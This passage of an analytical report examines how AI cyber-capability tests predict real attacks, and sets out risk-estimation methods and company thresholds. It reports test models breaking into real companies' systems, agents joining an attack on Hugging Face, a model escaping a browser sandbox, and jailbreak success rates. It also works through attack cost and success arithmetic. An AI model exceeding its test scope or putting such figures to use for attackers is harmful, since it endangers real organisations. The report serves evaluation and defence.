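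| 6 break-in runs out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed | 0.004% | How often a test run led to a real break-in |

The first result, from Anthropic's internal model, is the closest to a success rate for an AI working alone against production systems. The model scanned 9,000 targets and broke into one, but it may not have tried to break into them all. If it seriously attacked only 100, its success rate was 1%. It also stopped after realising that the company it had entered was real, so we don't know how many others it could have entered. One in 9,000 is too low as an estimate of its chance against a target it works on for hours. But even that rate would be enough for a criminal who will take any victim, since scanning a million similar targets would yield about 111 break-ins.

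The 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's package are even less typical. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. Most of those environments evidently contained the package. With one success in 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 32%, and it applies only to this package and this kind of system.

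The espionage campaign comes closest to measuring success against chosen organisations, but "a small number" of successes is too vague to calculate a rate. Three successes out of 30 would be 10% (confidence interval 2% to 27%), and five would be 17% (6% to 35%). Either would be the success rate of a team of people working with a 2025 model, not of a current model working alone.

The last figure measures how rarely tests went wrong in this way. It does not mean that an attack has a one-in-23,500 chance of success, because most of the 141,006 runs did not involve an attack on a real system.

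Anthropic's complete logs of the seven runs behind its four incidents could supply a better denominator. Someone could count every real system the models seriously tried to enter, the steps they spent on each and the attempts that failed. This would give a success rate against production systems whose owners had not prepared for a test, although seven runs would be a small and unusual sample.

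## Whether the same models score and rank alike across tests

Several models have now taken more than one kind of test, and a few have also entered real systems. Their results show how well one score predicts another in level, ranking and threshold. *Measurement Without Validity* distinguishes convergent evidence, which is agreement between tests of related abilities, from criterion validity, which is agreement with an outside result such as success against real companies. Published scores mostly provide convergent evidence, because hardly any model has a measured success rate against real systems.

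### Small tasks that hid a large difference

The clearest case is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular tested both on 22 small, separate tasks in three areas, on multi-stage scenarios, and on real products. AISI tested both on Zero Energy, its simulated network with no planted route.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
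| Small tasks: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Small tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

The models looked fairly similar on the small tasks, but those results were a very poor guide to Zero Energy. Part of the reason is a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to the maximum that a test can no longer show differences. Sol scored 94%, so its successor could gain at most six points, however much better it was.

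The scores are easier to compare as odds, the number of successes per failure. On the multi-stage scenarios, Sol's odds were 27 to 73, or 0.37, and Astra's were 59 to 41, or 1.44, which is 3.9 times as high. On FrontierCyber, Astra's odds were 3.5 times as high. Multiplying Sol's odds on the small tasks by 3.9 would raise its score from 94% to only 98% in network attack simulation, and from 85% to 96% in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra's actual scores of 100% are close to that. The small-task results are therefore consistent with a large improvement, but Sol's scores were already too high for these tasks to show it.

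An improvement of that size doesn't fully explain Zero Energy, though. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval starting at 72%. Suppose its true success rate was only 72%, and that Sol was four times as likely to fail at each of many fairly easy steps. Sol would still have completed the attack about 27% of the time (0.72⁴), and would have failed ten times in a row only about 4% of the time. Sol probably lacked something specific, perhaps the ability to do the original research that AISI saw in the newer models, or it needed a larger budget. The small tasks may not have required that research, in which case even a much larger set wouldn't have shown the difference.

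Success rates on Zero Energy have now reached a ceiling too, since GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it". Evaluators can still compare the two Astra models by time and cost, but not by success rate.

The evasion score needs a different explanation, because Sol started at 51% and had plenty of room to improve. Odds 3.9 times as high would have taken Astra to about 80%, but it scored 52%. A model can evidently get much better at breaking in without getting better at evading defences, so tests with no penalty for setting off alarms are weak evidence of evasion skill. Astra's advantage over Sol could be much smaller on a network with an active security team than on Zero Energy, where nobody investigated alerts.

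However, the evidence that models have stopped improving at evasion is weak. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 small tasks at least once and scored 100% in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. In such a small set, two very hard tasks can keep the average low.

### How long a task a model can complete

AISI tries to put models of different generations on one scale by measuring the length of the security tasks they can complete. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task in a collection of short, self-contained exercises. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI restricts this claim to tasks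 like those in its collection.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the length by 8 and the faster one by about 34. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it did not depend on one unusual result.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the limit of the test. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures, AISI could not tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks.

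The same models were much less reliable on AISI's simulated networks. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Reliability fell more than the attack's length alone would suggest. If GPT-5.5 had a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of expert work, a 30% success rate at 20 hours would imply about 62% at eight hours. Even 65%, the top of the confidence interval for three successes in ten, would imply only 84%. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on separate tasks of eight hours or more, so each hour's worth of work seems to have been harder for it on the simulated network.

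*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) likewise concludes that success at individual steps does not reliably predict success at a whole attack. On a network, a model has to choose its own targets and remember what it found hours earlier. It has to do much less of either in a self-contained exercise.

It can also be hard to tell which skill a failure reflects. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks but never completed Cooling Tower, the range with an industrial control system. The model got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

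The task lengths also depend heavily on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length for the best models from about two hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation because it exceeds the length of the longest task. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tight token limit can therefore make the best models look closer to the rest than they are, as an easy test does.

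### Level, ranking and threshold

The next table shows results for models that have taken several kinds of test. Some results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models that anyone can download with ones that only their developers can run. Others come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The study used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs.

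| Model | Separate tasks | Multi-stage attacks | Real products and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench: 24% | The Last Ones: 11 of 32 steps on average | – |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench: 32% | The Last Ones: 17 steps on average, completed in 1 of 10 runs | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with GLM-5.2 on AISI's small tasks | The Last Ones: 16 steps on average, never completed | An early version entered outside organisations' systems |
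| Claude Opus 4.7 | The 12 single-flaw machines: 100% | – | Entered a real company's systems during tests |
| GPT-5.5 | Five of AISI's six longest tasks in every attempt | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 runs | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | All six of AISI's longest tasks in every attempt | The Last Ones: 6 of 10 runs; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular's small tasks: 94%, 85%, 51% | Irregular's scenarios: 27%; Zero Energy: never | FrontierCyber: 15%; took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
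| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's small tasks: 100%, 100%, 52% | Irregular's scenarios: 59%; Zero Energy: 11 of 11 runs | FrontierCyber: 38% |

The gaps and different units in this table make it impossible to calculate one meaningful correlation. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that the field's benchmarks do not form a common scale because they differ in their tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success.

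Scores carry over poorly, even between tests of the same kind. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) ran six models on four sets of capture-the-flag tasks. The median share of runs that recovered the hidden string ranged from 36% on Cybench to 87% on another set. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two contests in 2025. Several AI teams solved 19 of 20 tasks in one, while the best AI team in the other solved 20 of 62. Yet the best AI teams finished in the top 5% and top 10% of all teams, so their standing against people changed much less than their scores. Since scores can change this much between exercises, nobody should expect them to match success rates against production systems.

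Benchmarks can also overstate or understate real-world performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they often overstate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings. But Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading models scored only about 50% or less on several security benchmarks, even though criminals were already using AI successfully. These observations are compatible because a business needs a model to do a particular job reliably, whereas a criminal can choose easy victims, try again after a failure and step in when the model gets stuck.

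The ranking carries over better between tests when the models' scores are far apart. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and the best US models beat both by a wide margin. GPT-6 Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on every test run on both.

Models that score alike on one test often score differently on another. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's small tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the small tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for security work. Raising the token limit on the small tasks did not change which models scored alike. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell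 whether the models stalled because they lacked a security skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

A ranking is also an average over tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An organisation whose weaknesses resemble those tasks could be in more danger from the older model.

Kimi K3's results show how a safety threshold based on one test can mislead. The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. A regulator who used that outcome as the threshold would have put Kimi K3 in the safer group. Yet in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, Kimi K3 took over a whole simulated company network without help. An intruder in a weakly defended network can often succeed without exploiting a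 browser, which is hard, specialised work.

Test results can also differ from how a model performs against real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but agents running it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they had many other agents to work with and different weaknesses to exploit. A model that fails a hard test can therefore still be dangerous. Similarly, Sol's success on an easy test did not show that it could get through a well-protected network.

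### Why correlations can mislead

Models' scores on two tests can correlate highly just because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A high correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the cheaper test can replace the more expensive one.

Suppose six invented models come from three generations, with two in each.

| Model | Small-task score | Network score |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1, model A | 20% | 10% |
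| Generation 1, model B | 30% | 5% |
| Generation 2, model C | 50% | 35% |
| Generation 2, model D | 60% | 30% |
| Generation 3, model E | 80% | 60% |
| Generation 3, model F | 90% | 55% |

The correlation between scores on the two tests is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Yet in every generation, the model with the better small-task score does worse on the network. Small-task scores predict the general trend, as release dates would have, but anyone using them to choose between two current models would pick the one that does worse on the network.

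*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reproducing 1,507 known flaws in real software. Models trained for software engineering succeeded on 2% or less, while the best general models managed about 20%. Coding and security skill had risen together in general models, but training for software engineering had not brought much security skill. PrivEsc-LLM, the small model trained for privilege escalation, was similarly limited and usually failed on the one class of flaw left out of its training.

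Small samples also make it hard to tell how closely two tests agree. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months, which is a large number for such an expensive test. If seven models gave a correlation of 0.8 between two tests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.97 under the usual assumptions. With twenty models, it would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. But models from the same company often share training methods and data, so twenty models may provide less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

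Correlations can also be misleadingly low. If an evaluator tests only the best current models, their scores may be so close together that luck accounts for most of the differences. Statisticians call this restricted range, and it gets worse when the test is so easy that these models score near the maximum. Among models that all score between 97% and 100% on small tasks, the correlation with success on a network could be near zero, even though a model that scored 20% would almost certainly fail on the network. The small tasks would still be useful for ruling out weak models.

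Scaffolds and budgets can distort the comparison in either direction. In *CyberGym*, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of tasks without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% without extended reasoning, so which model ranked higher depended on whether GPT-5 used it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that matching the scaffold to the model changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where teams attack and defend. Two tests of the same ability may therefore rank models differently if one uses a scaffold that suits model A and the other uses one that suits model B. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a benchmark result may hold only for the combination of model, scaffold and budget tested.

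A better comparison would use models released within a few months of each other, give each the same range of budgets on both tests, and try more than one scaffold. It would also check whether the small-task score predicts anything that the release date does not. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 comes fairly close, because the two models were released four months apart and had nearly equal scores on the small tasks. One got further into the network than the other.

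### Two meanings of "hardened"

Two results for GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict each other. Irregular concluded in September that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI reported in December that it had broken into a hardened network in every completed run.

They were describing different things. Irregular's FrontierCyber targets are real products, such as phones, databases and browsers. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but it evidently did not count the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into, whose sandbox was switched off. On this reading, a fully hardened product has every layer of protection turned on, and the attacker has to defeat each one.

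AISI used "hardened" for a whole network that its designers had set up carefully. An intruder in such a network can look for mistakes in how the parts connect instead of defeating its strongest product, and the models could start from one such mistake, the misconfigured router. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' own protections, so the individual machines were not fully hardened in Irregular's sense. GPT-6 Astra could therefore get through a carefully arranged network and still fail against a single product with every protection turned on.

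A hardened real organisation usually has people who respond to attacks, and Zero Energy had none. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The word "hardened" also appears in a threshold that affects how OpenAI releases its models. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level of concern, if the model can find and exploit new flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and could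 find and exploit new flaws in "many well-protected systems".

AISI's result fits the second condition well, because the models on Zero Energy had only a goal and worked out new techniques to reach it. Irregular's findings fit the first condition less well. GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a current database and a modern phone, but it solved none of the Elite challenges. OpenAI based its decision on its own tests and experts' judgement as well as public benchmarks, so it may have had stronger evidence, or it may have counted systems as hardened that Irregular would not. Two evaluators could agree on everything GPT-6 Astra did and still disagree about whether it meets the first condition, unless the threshold lists the protections a hardened system must have.

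## How to estimate operational risk from test results

No test so far covers a whole attack on a real organisation that is trying to stop it. An evaluator estimating the danger a model poses therefore has to combine several results and fill the gaps with judgement. The following procedure at least shows which parts of the estimate were measured and which rest on judgement.

1. Name the attacker, the kind of organisation and the outcome that counts as success.
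2. List the conditions that made the test easier or harder than a real attack.
3. Split the attack into stages that must all succeed.
4. Give each stage a range of probabilities, assuming the earlier stages worked, and record the source of each range.
5. Multiply the stages together.
6. Find the stage that adds most to the uncertainty.
7. Test that stage next.
8. Claim no more than the evidence covers.

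### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group has an AI agent about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with no working safeguards. The group attacks mid-sized companies that run their own Windows networks and use endpoint protection, and it succeeds if the agent takes control of a company's Windows domain. The risk from a spy agency that wanted one company's research would need a separate estimate, because the agency could spend far more on that company and would care more about staying hidden.

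Zero Energy is the closest test. It was easier than many real attacks because it skipped the initial break-in and nobody responded to alerts, but harder because the agent had no stolen password or internet access. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. The attack therefore splits into three stages. The ranges below are illustrative.

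| Stage | Evidence from tests | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Models have broken into real organisations, but nobody has measured how often they would succeed | 0.2–0.6 |
| Escalation and spread | Success in every completed run on Zero Energy, and in three to six of ten runs by older models on The Last Ones | 0.5–0.9 |
| Finishing before being stopped | No test of a model this capable against a security team | 0.1–0.7 |

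Incident records can help a little with the entry stage, by showing an evaluator which entry skills to test. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's latest annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through software exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. These records don't give a success rate, because the NCSC counted incidents and not failed attempts.

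The evidence for the last stage conflicts. In SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a survey by a company that sells simulated networks for training, 65% of security teams reported an average detection time of six hours or less, and 68% reported an average response time of six hours or less. If they are right, most of them would interrupt GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours. But the median intrusion in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered for 14 days, which would give the agent plenty of time to finish. The survey probably overstates how fast defenders are, since teams can't time their response to attacks they never notice and about a fifth didn't know their detection time, while Mandiant's figures probably understate it. A range of 0.1 to 0.7 reflects this disagreement.

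Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%, and multiplying the highest gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%. The group's chance of success per target is therefore between 1% and 38%.

Either end of the range requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If every value within a range is equally likely and the three errors are unrelated, the average is 11%, and 90% of the combinations fall between 3% and 23%. That narrower range depends on the errors being unrelated, but an evaluator who underrates the model in general will probably underrate it at every stage.

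Evaluators also have to avoid counting a defence twice. Zero Energy already had automated endpoint protection, so a range for escalation and spread based on that test partly accounts for that protection. The last stage should then cover only the people who investigate alerts and any further automatic defences.

### Mixing weak and strong organisations

Averaging each stage separately across very different companies can also give the wrong success rate, because a company that leaves easy ways in probably monitors its network poorly too. Suppose half the targets have the highest figure at every stage and the other half have the lowest. The average success rate is then midway between 38% and 1%, or about 19%. Multiplying the stage averages instead gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 11%.

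This error understates the risk by more than 40%, even though the average for every stage is correct. Separate estimates for weak and strong organisations, combined at the end, are safer. They take more work but are more useful, because a company can see which group it resembles.

### Choosing the next test

In the example, the highest estimate is about 38 times the lowest. The last stage, finishing before being stopped, contributes most to that gap, with a factor of 7. Entry contributes a factor of 3, and escalation and spread a factor of 1.8.

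In this example, a rough estimate of how defenders would do reduces the uncertainty more than an exact figure for escalation and spread. If a test with a real security team narrowed the probability for the last stage to 0.3–0.5, the overall range would shrink to 3–27%, with the highest estimate nine times the lowest. If evaluators instead learned that the chance of escalation and spread was exactly 0.7, the range would still be 1.4–29%, a factor of 21.

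That is a strong argument against spending much more effort on single-flaw machines for this purpose. They measure only part of the escalation and spread stage, which already has the narrowest range. But they take few resources to run, so an evaluator might still use them to catch a sudden improvement in a small model.

Which stage to test depends on the target organisation. If the targets were companies with no security monitoring at night, the probability of success at the last stage might be 0.6–0.9. That range would multiply the uncertainty in the overall estimate by only 1.5, so the evaluator should test entry instead.

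The stage with the most uncertain success rate isn't always the hardest one for the attacker. If a model were known to get through the entry stage exactly 5% of the time, entry would be a serious obstacle, but the evaluator would learn nothing by testing it again. Defenders would still want to keep that obstacle in place.

### A thousand targets

The risk implied by a success rate of 1% to 38% depends heavily on how many targets the attacker can try. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per attempt. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 and produce between 10 and 378 successes, so each success would cost between $444 and $16,800. A group that made more than $16,800 from an average victim would cover its AI costs even at a 1% success rate.

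Time wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. At 15.4 hours each, 1,000 attempts run one after another would take about 21 months, but 100 agents working in parallel would finish them in under a week.

The calculation leaves out some costs, such as servers, stolen passwords and the people who negotiate with victims. The $168 also covers only a successful attack from inside a network. A failed attempt might cost less if the group gave up as soon as the agent failed to get in, or more if the agent kept searching for a route that didn't exist.

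An attacker who can recognise weak targets pays much less per success. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 companies are weak, with a 38% chance of a successful attack, and the other 900 are strong, with a 1% chance. Attacking them all would produce about 47 successes at roughly $3,600 each. Attacking only the weak ones would produce 38 successes for a tenth of the total cost, or about $444 each. The average success rate across all 1,000 companies is less than 5%, which greatly understates the risk to weak companies and overstates it for strong ones.

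Attackers do seem to work this way. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* describes an NCSC warning about a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used automated tools to look for weaknesses in internet-facing services, took some services offline and broke into some systems. None of the vulnerabilities was new. The attackers often used cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers, so some may have paid much less than $168 per target.

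The NCSC also expects organisations with old technology and little money to fall behind and become more attractive targets, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. If so, they will receive a larger share of all attacks, and an average over every company in the country will become even less informative.

### Twelve successes on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. If its true success rate on that network were *p*, the chance of 12 successes would be *p*¹². This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is above 78% (a one-sided limit, unlike the two-sided intervals used elsewhere in this report). The range of 78% to 100% applies to Zero Energy and may not hold for escalation and spread on other networks.

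That would be a mistake, because the 78% does not apply to the next network, which might have no router fault or might be much easier. The worked example therefore uses a wider range of 0.5–0.9, which is a judgement about other networks based only partly on the 12 successes.

Repeated runs and extra networks reduce different kinds of error. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all networks and 10% of the time on the other half, so the true average is 50%. The next table shows the typical error (the standard deviation) in an evaluator's estimate of that average.

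| Test design | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One run on one network | 50 percentage points |
| 12 runs on one network | 41 points |
| 1,000 runs on one network | 40 points |
| One run on each of 12 networks | 14 points |

After 12 runs on one network, the evaluator will usually have a fairly good idea whether the rate there is 10% or 90%, and after 1,000 runs will be certain. But both rates are far from the 50% average across networks, and more runs on that network won't reduce this error. Spreading the same 12 runs over 12 randomly chosen networks cuts the error by about two-thirds.

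Evaluators have a financial reason to repeat runs on one network instead of adding networks, since 12 runs on Zero Energy would cost only about $2,000 at the median price, far less than building another network. They should therefore report the number of networks next to the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake "12 out of 12" for results from 12 different organisations.

### Published risk models

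The most detailed published version of this approach is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. The paper estimates yearly harm in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It applies this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

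Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success by splitting each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 aims, such as privilege escalation. Their model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the step before, as in the worked example. They considered modelling one typical network in detail but decided against it, partly because AI's effects vary across networks and no single network could represent them all.

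To connect each step to a benchmark, experts read a description of a benchmark task and estimate how likely the step is to succeed if the attacker has an AI that can solve that task and all the easier ones. The benchmarks are Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Nine security experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates, then revised them after a discussion with the others.

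That was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

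In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated total risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The AI estimators' stated reason was that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues point to another cause. The AI estimators' ranges were often narrower than those of the no-AI estimates they started from, and cutting off the high values lowered the average. At least part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

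Human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. So even a perfect measurement of a model's success rate would leave great uncertainty about harm, because nobody knows how many groups would use the model or how often.

The model also assumes that defenders don't improve their defences in response to AI, which makes it too pessimistic if they do. It requires every step to succeed and leaves out alternative attack paths, although experts are asked to allow for repeated use of the same kind of step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests building defences into the same kind of model. In its phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on both how well the AI writes and how well the company filters its email. The example is only a sketch, and the paper calls for more research on how to build such models.

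### Attack costs and bottlenecks

Google DeepMind took a different approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Its researchers assembled a collection of typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large set of incident records from Google and Mandiant. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages where help from AI would make the most difference, and asked experts how much each stage of some past attacks had cost relative to the others.

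Cost matters because AI can increase risk without making any new attack possible. If an existing attack becomes cheaper, it might be worth launching against companies that were previously too small to target. Suppose entry accounts for 60% of an attack's cost and privilege escalation for 5%. An AI that halved the cost of entry would make the whole attack 30% cheaper. An AI that eliminated the cost of privilege escalation would make it only 5% cheaper, even though it would score 100% on a set of single-flaw machines that test privilege escalation.

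The weakness of this approach is that relative costs don't give a probability of success. A stage that was easy for experts might still stop an AI, as happened when models got stuck on a password that a person would have tried at once. An evaluator can use costs to choose which stages to test, then use probabilities to interpret the results.

Some researchers think capability scores are the wrong thing to emphasise. Murray and colleagues cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), among other critics, for the point that benchmarks studied in isolation miss how capabilities combine, how attackers behave and what the target is like. Swanda is also one of Murray's co-authors, so this isn't independent support. Still, the criticism fits the evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy but helped to break into Hugging Face, and neither result would have been a good guide to the other. This is a reason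 to add attackers and targets to the estimate while keeping the scores, since without the scores the estimate for escalation and spread would be even more of a guess.

### Company thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking covers the ability to find new flaws in many hardened critical systems and to attack hardened targets in new ways.

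In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet those controls. Acting before being certain is sensible when missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than a delay.

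By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. The model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws it had found to go from an ordinary account to full administrator control. The operating system result is much stronger evidence of privilege escalation skill than a perfect score on the 12 single-flaw machines, because nobody planted the flaws. The browser result also goes well beyond Irregular's,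 which had the sandbox switched off. But two hardened products are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would extend.

Unlike the worked example, a threshold like this one covers only what a model can do to strong targets, not how many people could use the model for attacks or how many weak targets they would find. A cheap, publicly downloadable model below the Critical level could therefore add more to the yearly harm than a model above it.

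Thresholds also don't measure how much safeguards help. Murray and colleagues argue that a company can't show its safeguards are sufficient without estimating the remaining risk. They suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. This chance is hard to estimate. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other systems that watch for misuse and can block it, so the true figure could be much lower. An attacker might also need many successful requests to complete one attack.

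A company can apply a threshold without figures for attackers, targets and defenders. A full risk estimate needs those figures, and the company doesn't have most of them. It is probably sensible to use the threshold to decide when to act, and a risk estimate to decide whether the action was enough.

### Objections

An obvious objection to these estimates is that multiplying experts' guesses only produces another guess. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) responds that other dangerous industries also rely on expert judgement, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of it to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison has limits, because nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and attackers, unlike pumps, look for a target's weakest point.

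The SaferAI study shows how unreliable individual experts can be. Experts ought to be less certain when their estimates are far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the second figure. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

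Someone who says, without giving numbers, that a model "could pose a serious risk to companies" has still made assumptions about entry, spread and detection, but readers can't see or correct them. If the ranges are written out, a reader who thinks security teams would stop nine attacks in ten can change the figure for the last stage in the example to 0.1, which puts the overall estimate between 1% and 5%.

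A range of 1% to 38% is too wide to help a bank decide whether its own defences are good enough. It can still help a government decide whether to warn weakly defended companies about mass attacks, because even 1% would give an attacker ten victims per thousand targets. An evaluator should therefore check whether the decision would be the same at every value in the range, in which case more testing can wait.

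The estimates also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may no longer describe how criminals work, and AI models change faster than that. Defenders change too, and Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026. Every estimate should state its date, the model and the token budget.

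Incident records provide a rough check. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support. A single group that broke into 378 British companies in a year would have exceeded the 337 by itself. Many victims never contact the NCSC, and the Astra models came out after the period ended, so these records don't rule out the high end of the range for attacks today. But they would have been a good reason to doubt claims in early 2026 that AI was already achieving such results on a large scale. According to Martin, nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in patches as late as September. The NCSC's later warning suggests that this was starting to change.

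### What the NCSC concluded from Zero Energy

The NCSC had to make this kind of judgement in public on 1 December 2026, when AISI released the Zero Energy results. Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC's blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), for organisations that wanted to know what the test meant for them.

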